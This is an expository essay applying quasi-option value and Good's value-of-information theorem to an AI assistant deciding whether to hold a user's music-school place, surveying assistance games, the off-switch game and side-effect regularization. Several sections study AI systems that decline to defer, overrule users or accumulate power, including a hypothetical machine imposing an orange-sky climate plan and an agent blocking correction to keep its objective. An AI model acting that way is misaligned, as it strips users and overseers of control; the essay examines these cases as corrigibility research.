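# An Assistant's Uncertainty About Its User and the User's Uncertainty About Themselves: Which Gives a Reason to Keep Options Open

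## Two kinds of uncertainty and the value of waiting

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible step while there is still something to learn. Economists introduced the idea in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, where a government can postpone building but cannot undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, note that it applies to private decisions as well as public ones. A private decision may now be carried out by an AI assistant, which answers letters, makes bookings, cancels subscriptions and deletes files on someone's behalf.

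An assistant often has to act without knowing what its user wants. A wrong guess does little harm if the act is easy to reverse, but otherwise waiting seems prudent, and "quasi-option value" seems to be the right term for the value of waiting. But the assistant may be uncertain for different reasons. The user may know what they want and not have said so. The user may not know either, in which case waiting might reveal an answer that no question could get today. Or there may be no answer yet, and waiting would only give the user time to form one.

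### Who is uncertain, and about what

Suppose Mira holds a place at a music school, and an assistant handles her correspondence. The school has asked about her plans. Mira, or the assistant for her, can give the place up now, take it up now, or hold it until spring and decide then. Giving it up is final because the school passes the place to the next applicant. For simplicity, taking it up is final too.

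Suppose Mira has wanted to be a musician since she was nine but has never told the assistant. The assistant is uncertain about a preference that Mira knows she has. One question would resolve this uncertainty, provided that she answers candidly and the assistant understands her.

Now suppose Mira can't say whether music suits her. She has played alone for years and has never rehearsed with other people six hours a day. There is a fact about how she would take to that life, but neither she nor the assistant knows it. This is self-uncertainty, and if the assistant asked her about it, she would honestly answer that she doesn't know.

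Or suppose that Mira's values are unformed. Whether a musical life will matter to her depends on the friends, teachers and habits of the coming months, and nothing about her today settles it. Even someone who knew her present mind completely would find no hidden preference. This section is titled "Two kinds of uncertainty" because one could dispute whether this last case involves uncertainty about Mira's preferences at all.

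Real people mix the three. Mira may know that she loves playing, not know whether she could bear the auditions, and have no settled attitude to fame.

Some numbers make the choice definite. The units are arbitrary, and the chance that music suits her is one in four.

| Choice | Music suits Mira (0.25) | Music does not suit her (0.75) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the place now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
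| Give it up in spring | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take it up, now or in spring | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

Giving up the place has some value because it frees her time and money for other plans, but less in spring, when some of those plans will have lapsed. The figures are the same in all three situations, but the 0.25 means something different in each. If Mira knows what she wants, it is the assistant's guess about something she could state. If she is unsure what she wants, it is her own estimate, and perhaps the assistant's as well. If her values are unformed, it is at most a forecast of the person she will become.

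### What learning is worth

The value of information is how much better one should expect a decision to go if one learns something before making it. The basic result about it carries the name of I. J. Good, a British statistician who published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good showed that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses. For an observation that reveals everything relevant, the theorem fits on one line:

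E[ maxₐ U(a, θ) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

Here a is an act, θ (theta) is the unknown state of the world, U is utility, a number for how good the result is, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. On the left, the agent learns θ and then picks the best act for it. On the right, she picks one act and keeps it whatever θ turns out to be. The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The inequality still holds if the observation gives only a clue about θ. In that case, each act's expected utility given the clue replaces U(a, θ), and E averages over the possible clues.

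In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms proves this by writing out the value of choosing now and the value of choosing after an experiment. Both contain the same terms, and they differ only in whether the agent picks the best act before or after summing over the experiment's possible results. The expected utility of each act is a sum of parts, one for each result. An agent who chooses beforehand gets all the parts of a single act, while an agent who chooses afterwards can pick a different act for each result. The second agent could always choose the same act as the first, so her expected utility cannot be lower. It is strictly higher unless one act is best whatever the result.

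In spring Mira can either take up the place or give it up. If she has learned nothing by then, giving it up has the better average, 3. If she has learned whether music suits her, she takes up the place when music suits her and gives it up when it doesn't, for an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75. So the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by 1.75.

The theorem rests on several assumptions that Skyrms spells out. The acts and states must be the same before and after the experiment. In his counterexample, taken from an Abbott and Costello routine, Costello must keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs properly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment reveals has no reason to want the result. The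 theorem also assumes a particular form of decision theory, and Skyrms shows that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's version, which counts an act as evidence about the state of the world.

The assumption that matters most for Mira is that, in Good's proof as Torsell reconstructs it, each pairing of an act with a hypothesis has one utility, which stays fixed while the probabilities change. The theorem doesn't require θ to be a fact that already exists. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in which a firm can build a widget factory now or wait to see whether the price of widgets goes up or down. Nobody can discover next year's price today, but waiting for it still has value because a given profit will be worth the same to the firm next year whichever way the price goes.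 If Mira in spring measured a musical life on a different scale from the one she uses now, the 10 and the 3 would no longer be amounts of the same thing, and the average of 4.75 would have no clear meaning.

Good's agent also loses nothing by making her observation. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that postponing a final decision is strictly better when waiting loses nothing and brings evidence that might change the decision. But each month Mira holds the place, giving it up becomes less rewarding, and by spring she has lost a full unit.

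### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out how to handle such cases while thinking about conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of environmental damage treated uncertain costs as certain, and argued that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment. Claude Henry described an "irreversibility effect" in the same year. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later examined how option value relates to the value of information.

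In the model that Fisher and Hanemann distil from this work, a planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much later. Development is irreversible, and the planner knows its present benefits but not its future ones. Benefits rise linearly with the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. The planner calculates the value of leaving the land undeveloped now, first assuming that the uncertainty will be resolved before the later decision and then assuming that it won't. The quasi-option value is the first value minus the second. It is never negative, for the same mathematical reason as in Good's theorem.

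Their example is a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to produce a perennial crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they estimate the expected future benefit at $3.111 billion for developing the land and $0.763 billion for preserving it. Even though development has the much higher expected future benefit, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop only if the present benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

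Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the cleanest formulas. There are two periods. In the first the decision-maker either preserves (x₁ = 0) or takes the irreversible step (x₁ = 1). If she has preserved, she faces the same choice again in the second period, as x₂. Her welfare is u₁ in the first period and u₂ in the second, and the true value of θ comes out in between. The value of preserving for someone who expects to learn is

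Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ max u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

and for someone who can postpone the choice but expects to learn nothing it is

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

where each maximum runs over the two choices of x₂. Quasi-option value is the difference:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

For Mira, x₁ = 0 means keeping the place until spring and x₁ = 1 means giving it up now. Keeping it brings her nothing in the meantime, so u₁(0) is zero. If she won't learn by spring whether music suits her, keeping the place is worth the larger of 2.5 and 3, which is 3. Giving it up now is worth 4, so she should give it up. If she will know by spring, keeping the place is worth 4.75. The quasi-option value is 4.75 − 3 = 1.75, and the net advantage of keeping the place over giving it up now is 4.75 − 4 = 0.75. These differ by 1, the amount she loses by waiting.

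Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the net benefit of preservation. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, showed that A. Myrick Freeman had done this in an article denying that quasi-option value must be positive. He had calculated the net benefit, which can be positive or negative. Suppose that giving up the place now were worth 5 to Mira instead of 4. She would learn exactly as much by spring, and the quasi-option value would still be 1.75, but keeping the place would leave her 0.25 worse off, so she should let it go. Arrow and Fisher had recognized from the start that irreversibility counts against a step but may be outweighed. Showing that an assistant would learn something by waiting is therefore not enough to show that it should wait.

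Dixit and Pindyck, in a 1994 book on investment, defined an option value of their own. They take the best a decision-maker can do if she may act now or later and learns in between, and subtract the best she can do if she must act now or never. In Traeger's notation, where the superscript n marks the now-or-never choice,

DPOV = max{ Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0) } − max{ Vⁿ(1), Vⁿ(0) }

For Mira the first maximum is 4.75. The second is 4, because giving up the place now is worth 4 and committing herself to it is worth 2.5. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 0.75. Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of postponing if one learns. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were equivalent. His derivation subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms they share, which is valid if waiting would be best even without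 learning. Without learning, Mira should give up the place at once, so in her case the terms do not cancel and the two values differ by one. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with correcting Fisher's argument in 2005.

Each measure has its own decision rule. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the decision-maker should postpone. The quasi-option value must be added to what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to take the step later even if one learns nothing. For Mira the simple option value is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which brings the sum to 2.25. She should give up the place now only if doing so beats a firm commitment to music by more than that sum. Giving it up is better by only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so she should wait. The surplus is again 0.75. Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value to anyone who only wants to know whether to wait, and the quasi-option value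 to anyone who wants to see how much learning contributes to the answer.

Writers in this literature use the term "quasi-option value" differently. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook of cost-benefit analysis, uses it for the expected gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which is 0.75 for Mira. Fisher and Hanemann call the larger amount, 1.75 for Mira, a conditional value of information, because it is conditional on not having taken the step. They show that it is at least as great as the ordinary, unconditional value of information. Mira's unconditional value is 0.75, because the prospect of knowing by spring raises the value of her whole decision from 4 to 4.75.

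Suppose the one-in-four chance is instead a probability p. Keeping the place with learning is worth 3 + 7p, which exceeds 4 when p is above one in seven, or about 0.14. Below that, Mira should give up the place even though she is sure to know the truth by spring. The quasi-option value peaks at 2.1 when p is 0.3. Above 0.3, she would take up the place in spring even without news, so learning helps only if it shows that she shouldn't.

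### What has to be in place

Quasi-option value gives someone a reason to wait only if three conditions hold: the step is irreversible, information arrives after they could take the step, and that information could change a later choice. Mira's numbers show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

Suppose the school would give her the place back in spring if she returned the 4 she had gained by giving it up. She could then give it up now, find out whether music suits her, and reclaim the place only if it does. That would get her an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, more than the 4.75 she gets by keeping the place. Learning whether music suits her is still valuable, but she can use what she learns either way, so it is no longer a reason to keep the place. Most real cases lie somewhere between this one and a permanent loss. The OECD chapter gives the example of a cleared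 forest, which may grow back looking much like the old one but with a different ecology.

Waiting makes sense only if Mira will learn the answer later but by the spring deadline. If she won't know until summer, keeping the place is worth 3 and she should give it up now. If she could know today, she would take up the place or give it up at once, and the average would again be 5.5. An immediate answer adds 1.5 to the 4 she can otherwise count on, twice as much as an answer in spring adds, but it gives her no reason to wait because she would already have it.

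For waiting to help, it must also be possible to get the information while waiting. Fisher and Hanemann, in their reply to Freeman, distinguish independent learning, which happens whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, which requires some development. Research on medicinal plants is an example of independent learning, while exploratory drilling for oil off the Californian coast is an example of dependent learning, where the prospect of learning strengthens the case for going ahead. The figure of 4.75 depends on Mira being able to learn about herself while the place is held, for example by joining an orchestra for the winter. If she could find out whether music suits her only by attending the school, she would know no more in spring and be one unit worse off for holding the place.

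What Mira learns must also be able to change what happens to the place in spring. If a musical life were worth at most 2 to her, she would give up the place in spring whatever she had found out, and the quasi-option value would be zero. It would also be zero if the assistant would release the place in spring regardless of what she told it. According to Fisher, the option to postpone is valuable only because one learns by waiting, and the information is valuable only because one is still free to act on it.

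### The question and three answers

In every calculation where Mira gains by waiting, something unknown now becomes known in time to guide the choice in spring. The formulas don't specify who lacks this knowledge or whether there is anything to know yet. In which of the three situations can the missing knowledge arrive in time: when the assistant is uncertain about preferences Mira already knows, when Mira is uncertain about herself, or when her values have yet to form?

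One view is that the assistant's uncertainty is enough to give it a reason to keep Mira's options open. This view draws on assistance games, models in which a human and a machine both pursue the human's reward, which the human knows and the machine must infer. An assistant that expects to find out what Mira wants has a reason to keep her place open, even if she has known all along. A second view is that the reason comes from Mira's own uncertainty, because the assistant can ask her for whatever she already knows and needs to wait only for what she has yet to find out. A third view is that unformed values are not information, because there is nothing yet for Mira or the assistant to discover, so any reason to protect her options while her values take shape must be something other than quasi-option value.

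## The view that the assistant's uncertainty is enough

An assistant answering the music school's letter does not know what the place is worth to Mira, just as a planner who leaves wild land alone does not yet know what the land will be worth. The formulas for quasi-option value apply equally to both kinds of uncertainty. Even if Mira has known the answer since she was nine, the assistant does not know it, so it can learn something by waiting.

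Computer scientists developed this idea in assistance games because they worried that a machine might stop people from interfering with it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to do this, because interference might keep it from reaching the goal. A machine that is unsure what people want might instead have a reason to let them interfere.

### A reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses two shortcomings of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches what a person does and infers her reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is for her. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that she wants coffee. But a robot that then wants coffee for itself is no use to her, and if she makes coffee as efficiently as she can, she doesn't show the robot where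 she keeps the spare beans. The paper therefore describes a game in which the robot works to maximize the human's reward and both players take part in the learning.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ. The human observes θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players see the current state s and choose actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and the two actions. Both players aim to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Although no rule requires learning or teaching, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it, because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

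In their smallest example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she cared mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

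Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, because θ is the only private information in the game. Their definition of the game also keeps θ constant and lets the human observe it before her first move, so only the robot is uncertain about the reward. The definition therefore doesn't cover someone who is unsure of her own preferences.

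### Letting the user say no

The same group used this framework in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their model, the robot is considering an action that would bring the human a utility of U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which brings her U, switch itself off, which brings her 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

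Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the off-switch game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. Mira's assistant plays the same game when it drafts a letter giving up her place and shows her the draft before sending it.

If the human is rational, she approves the action when U is at least zero and rejects it otherwise. Deferring therefore brings her U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone must choose first and can expect only max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

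Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is Good's inequality with two acts, and so Δ is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem adds that Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good for the human and might be bad for her. It can be almost certain that the action is good and still do better by deferring. They also write the incentive as

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

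The first quantity in the braces is how much better deferring is than switching off, which is the good the action does when she approves it. The second is how much better deferring is than acting at once, which is the harm she prevents by saying no. Without the option to defer, the robot would take the better of the other two courses, so the gain from deferring is the smaller of the two quantities.

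*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking would bring her a utility between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Rob could only book or do nothing, it should book. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she rejects it, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. The extra 8 comes from avoiding bookings that Alice would dislike, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average utility of −20.

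Alice's answer helps only because it depends on what she wants. If she tossed a coin to decide, asking would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random veto to lightning that happens to disable the robot.

Suppose the hotel gives no refunds. The booking is then irreversible, Alice's answer arrives after Rob could have booked, and the answer can change what Rob does, so all three conditions for quasi-option value hold. If Rob waits and hears from Alice, the open decision is worth 18. If Rob waits and hears nothing, it is worth 10, since Rob will book anyway. The quasi-option value is 8, which is also the net gain from waiting, because waiting does no harm. Alice knew what she wanted throughout, so anyone who holds that quasi-option value requires a user who is unsure of herself has to explain why this example doesn't count.

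Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that the user can tell whether a particular proposal is good for her, even if she cannot write down her utility function. Mira might be unable to explain how much music matters to her and still know, when she sees the draft, that the assistant must not send it.

### Asking Mira

Rob waits only until Alice answers, while Mira's assistant is considering whether to hold a place until spring. Suppose again that Mira knows what she wants but has never told the assistant, so from the assistant's point of view there is a one in four chance that music suits her.

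| What the assistant does | Music suits Mira (0.25) | Music does not suit her (0.75) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the place now, on its own guess | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks today and does what she says | 10 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Holds the place and hears from her in spring | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Holds the place and never hears from her | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant should not act on its guess, since asking Mira today is better by 1.5. Asking today is also better than waiting until spring, by 0.75. Whether the assistant asks today or waits, Mira gets the place if she wants it. But if she doesn't want it, asking today lets her give it up while doing so is still worth 4.

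Once she has answered, the assistant has no reason to keep holding the place. So its uncertainty gives it a reason not to act before asking, as the theorem on deferring establishes. That doesn't mean it should keep her options open for months, since it can end its uncertainty this afternoon by asking her.

In some assistance games the user doesn't even have to answer a question. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side. Since this is a correct step toward either shape, a robot that treats it merely as work on the task remains unsure. If that robot initially gave the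 first shape a probability below one in three, it will go on to build the second, whatever she does. A better robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, since only that shape needs one there, and so it knows her goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. These conditions are demanding, but a user who can write a one-line reply is often close to meeting them.

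The calculation changes if the assistant can't reach Mira. Suppose she has joined a research ship for the winter and will have no contact with anyone until spring. She still knows exactly what she wants. The quasi-option value of holding the place is 1.75, as before, and holding it beats giving it up now by 0.75. So an assistant's uncertainty about preferences its user already knows can create quasi-option value over a long delay, provided the delay comes from being unable to communicate with the user.

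The assistant may not be sure that it will hear from her in time. If the chance that it will is q, holding the place is worth 3 + 1.75q, which exceeds 4 only when q is above 4/7, or about 57%.

### An objective that arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) built a general model of such delays in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Side effect regularization is a family of methods for discouraging an AI system from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. To identify the problem these methods solve, Turner and colleagues proposed the delayed specification game, an assistance game in which the human announces her complete reward function at a random time t. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about the reward function and can't bring the announcement forward. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who may wait where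 many likely customers are close by, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

After the announcement, the assistant simply does whatever is best for the reward function it has heard. What remains is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, to follow in the meantime. Their Theorem 2.7 gives the value of any such policy as a sum of two terms:

value of π = (1 − γ) E[ Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ, γ) ]

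Here sᵢ is the state that the assistant has reached after i steps, and R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is therefore the reward that the assistant can expect to collect up to the announcement, when it has only its best guess to go on. The second term measures how well placed it will be when the announcement comes. For γ between 0 and 1,

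POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V* is the most discounted reward that the assistant could collect from state s if it knew the true reward function R, and E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current step, which the assistant can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. POWER is thus an average of maxima, like the left side of Good's inequality. It is high in states from which the assistant could do well whichever reward function it heard. While the assistant holds Mira's place it can serve her whether she wants to be a musician or not, and after giving the place up it can serve her well only if she doesn't.

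The theorem also implies that this flexibility helps only when the human will announce her reward function but hasn't yet. As the expected wait grows without limit, the second term vanishes, and the assistant can do no better than maximize R̄. An assistant that will never hear from Mira should therefore give up the place now for 4 instead of ending up with 3. If the human announces her reward function before the assistant has done anything, as when Mira answers the question today, there is no waiting period, and all policies for that period are equally good.

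Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the announcement has the same probability p of arriving at each step. The assistant should then act as if its reward in each state were

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[ R(s) ] + p E[ V*(s, γ) ]

and as if its discount factor were (1 − p)γ. The first part is the expected reward of being in the state, and the second is what the state would be worth if the announcement came there. A larger p shifts weight from the first part to the second. An assistant that expects to wait ten steps on average should set p to one tenth. The result has a practical use as well. Problems in which an agent must plan around something it can't observe are very hard to solve in general, but the theorem replaces this one with an ordinary planning problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

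Mira's case illustrates the effect of p. Suppose that spring is three months away, that giving up the place becomes worth a third of a unit less each month, and that the assistant has the same chance of reaching her at the end of each month. Working backward from spring shows that the assistant should hold the place if that monthly chance is above about one in five. At one in five, the chance of reaching her before the deadline is slightly below one half. This is less than the four in seven needed when she can reply only in spring, because an earlier reply avoids some of the loss from waiting.

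Turner and colleagues tested their criterion in two gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In both, the agent earns a reward for standing on a goal square. In the environment called Options, it can reach the goal in a way that pushes a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. In Damage, it may bump into a person who is pacing back and forth. They compared an ordinary agent, trained only to reach the goal, with an agent that used attainable utility preservation, or AUP, a method that Turner and others had introduced in 2020. The AUP agent maximizes

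R_AUP(s, a) = R_env(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_env is the reward for reaching the goal. The agent also has n auxiliary reward functions. Here n is 20, and the experimenters drew the functions at random. Q*ᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The sum therefore penalizes any action that changes what the agent could achieve for other purposes, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

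Each agent followed its own policy for ten steps. The experimenters then scored it on a "true" reward function that it had never seen, counting what it had earned so far and the most it could still earn from the state it had reached. The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| True reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions, average difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
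| 1,000 random functions, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages in the third row are unsurprising, because Turner and colleagues designed AUP for these cases. The last row is more informative. Even when the true reward function favored pushing the crate, the AUP agent lost very little by leaving it alone for ten steps, since it could still push the crate afterward. The results for the random functions are less consistent. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of them in Options but on only 49% in Damage, and Turner and colleagues say that they don't know why. They also haven't shown that AUP is the optimal policy for any delayed specification game. Their experiments, run in two very small worlds, support their criterion as a measure of whether an agent avoids side effects.

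### Whose options the assistant preserves

POWER measures what the assistant can do. Using this measure is harmless in the delayed specification game because the human only announces her reward function. Her actions don't otherwise change the world, so she has no options of her own that the assistant could take away.

Right after proving Theorem 2.7, Turner and colleagues warn that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own POWER in an environment it shares with people. The agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its present objective, or it might move too far away for them to reach it. An assistant could prepare for whatever Mira might announce in spring by taking control of her accounts, her calendar and her correspondence with the school. This would let it do more for her but leave her able to do less without it. Theorem 2.7 therefore doesn't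 show that an uncertain assistant has a reason to keep Mira's options open. It could show this only if preserving the assistant's ability to act also preserved hers, as it does when the assistant merely leaves a letter unsent.

### Assistants that refuse to listen or obey

Neth doubts that uncertainty about a user's preferences is enough to make an assistant defer. Good's theorem is about agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will revise their probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to look at evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. So may an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Even an agent that maximizes expected utility will sometimes do better to refuse free information if it thinks it might revise its beliefs wrongly. Neth expects advanced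 AI agents to think this about themselves, since conditionalization is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

One could reply that developers should not build assistants that are averse to risk or ambiguity. Neth answers that many people have these attitudes and may want their assistants to share them. But his argument is against the claim that a suitably uncertain agent will always defer. One exception is enough to refute that claim, but the assistant still has a reason to ask in most cases. Mira's assistant expects to do 1.5 units better by asking, and a slight doubt about its own updating would not cancel that gain.

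A numerical example illustrates Neth's other objection. Suppose that Rob is now fairly confident that Alice will like the hotel, and believes that her utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the probability that her answer is wrong is ε, asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

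This threshold is low because Rob had little to learn. With the original range of −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε for asking, which is better than booking outright if ε is below about 31%. For Mira's assistant, asking today and obeying is worth 5.5 − 4.5ε, which beats giving up the place without asking if she answers wrongly less than one time in three. Wängberg and colleagues worked out the expected value of deferring for any belief about U and any rates of human error. Their calculation implies that asking beats acting at once if the losses the user would rightly prevent outweigh the gains she would wrongly prevent, each weighted by its probability.

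Neth's example doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because when Rob defers, it learns Alice's answer but also gives up the option of booking if she says no. If Rob could hear her answer and still choose freely, hearing it could never make the decision worse. But with ε at 2%, Rob would book whatever she said, so hearing her answer first would be worth the same as booking outright and would create no quasi-option value.

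Perhaps Rob is right to overrule Alice if her answers are less reliable than its own judgment. Neth accepts that this can be rational, but points out that it depends on Rob's prior, the probabilities Rob starts with. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify a person's utility function correctly. If they have to specify the right prior instead, they may have an equally hard problem. In Neth's most worrying case, which Russell also uses, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident machine that knew that people's answers could be misleading might carry out the plan without asking anyone.

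### When the assistant knows things that the user doesn't

In the off-switch game, the user knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant may do better not to defer, even if the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

In their example, the user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

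| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since it never does much damage, and asks only about modern code, which can crash her computer. She answers by the same rule as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. If both follow this plan, she can also infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

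Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her before acting. If she can see the whole number, under the best plan it runs one kind of code without asking. They also found cases in which the assistant deferred less because it knew less or could send the user one more message. Extra information or an extra message never lowers the payoff of the best plan, so a designer who added either and measured only the payoff would not notice that the user had lost some control.

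However, if the user knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is always an optimal plan in which the assistant defers every time. In the file example, it would report which kind of code it has, and she would run the code only on the matching version, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. An assistant that asks Mira about the place should therefore tell her anything it knows that she doesn't, such as a change in the fees or a new deadline. If it can tell her everything, the objection no longer applies. But an assistant with a lot of private information may not be able to fit it all into a message she has time to read.

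### What happens as the assistant learns

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain will have less incentive to defer as it gets to know its user. Asking was worth 8 to Rob when Alice's utility could be anywhere from −40 to 60, but only 0.5 when the range was −10 to 90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the incentive for normally distributed beliefs, and it falls to zero as the spread of the distribution does.

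If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the incentive can turn negative. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the user lets the robot go ahead, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what her corrections would cost if they had nothing to do with U. The first term is what they gain by being sensitive to U, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is completely certain of U will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

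Let p be the probability Mira's assistant gives to music suiting her. As long as p is below 0.4, asking her today is worth 6p more than giving up the place unasked. If the assistant can't reach her until spring, holding the place is worth 7p − 1 more than giving it up. Suppose the assistant has read her letters for a year and lowered p from 0.25 to 0.1. Asking would still gain 0.6, but waiting until spring would lose 0.3. An assistant that can't reach her should then give up the place, although it still thinks there is one chance in ten that she wants it. Asking also has a small downside, and Garber and colleagues note that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results about the off-switch game hold only if it has none. If each interruption left Mira a tenth of a unit worse off, the assistant should stop asking once p fell below one in sixty.

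If the assistant has learned correctly, it is right not to ask, since a question whose answer it already knows wastes Mira's time. The danger is an assistant that is confident and wrong. Designers can't avoid this simply by making every assistant very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted deferred more but did less for its users, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

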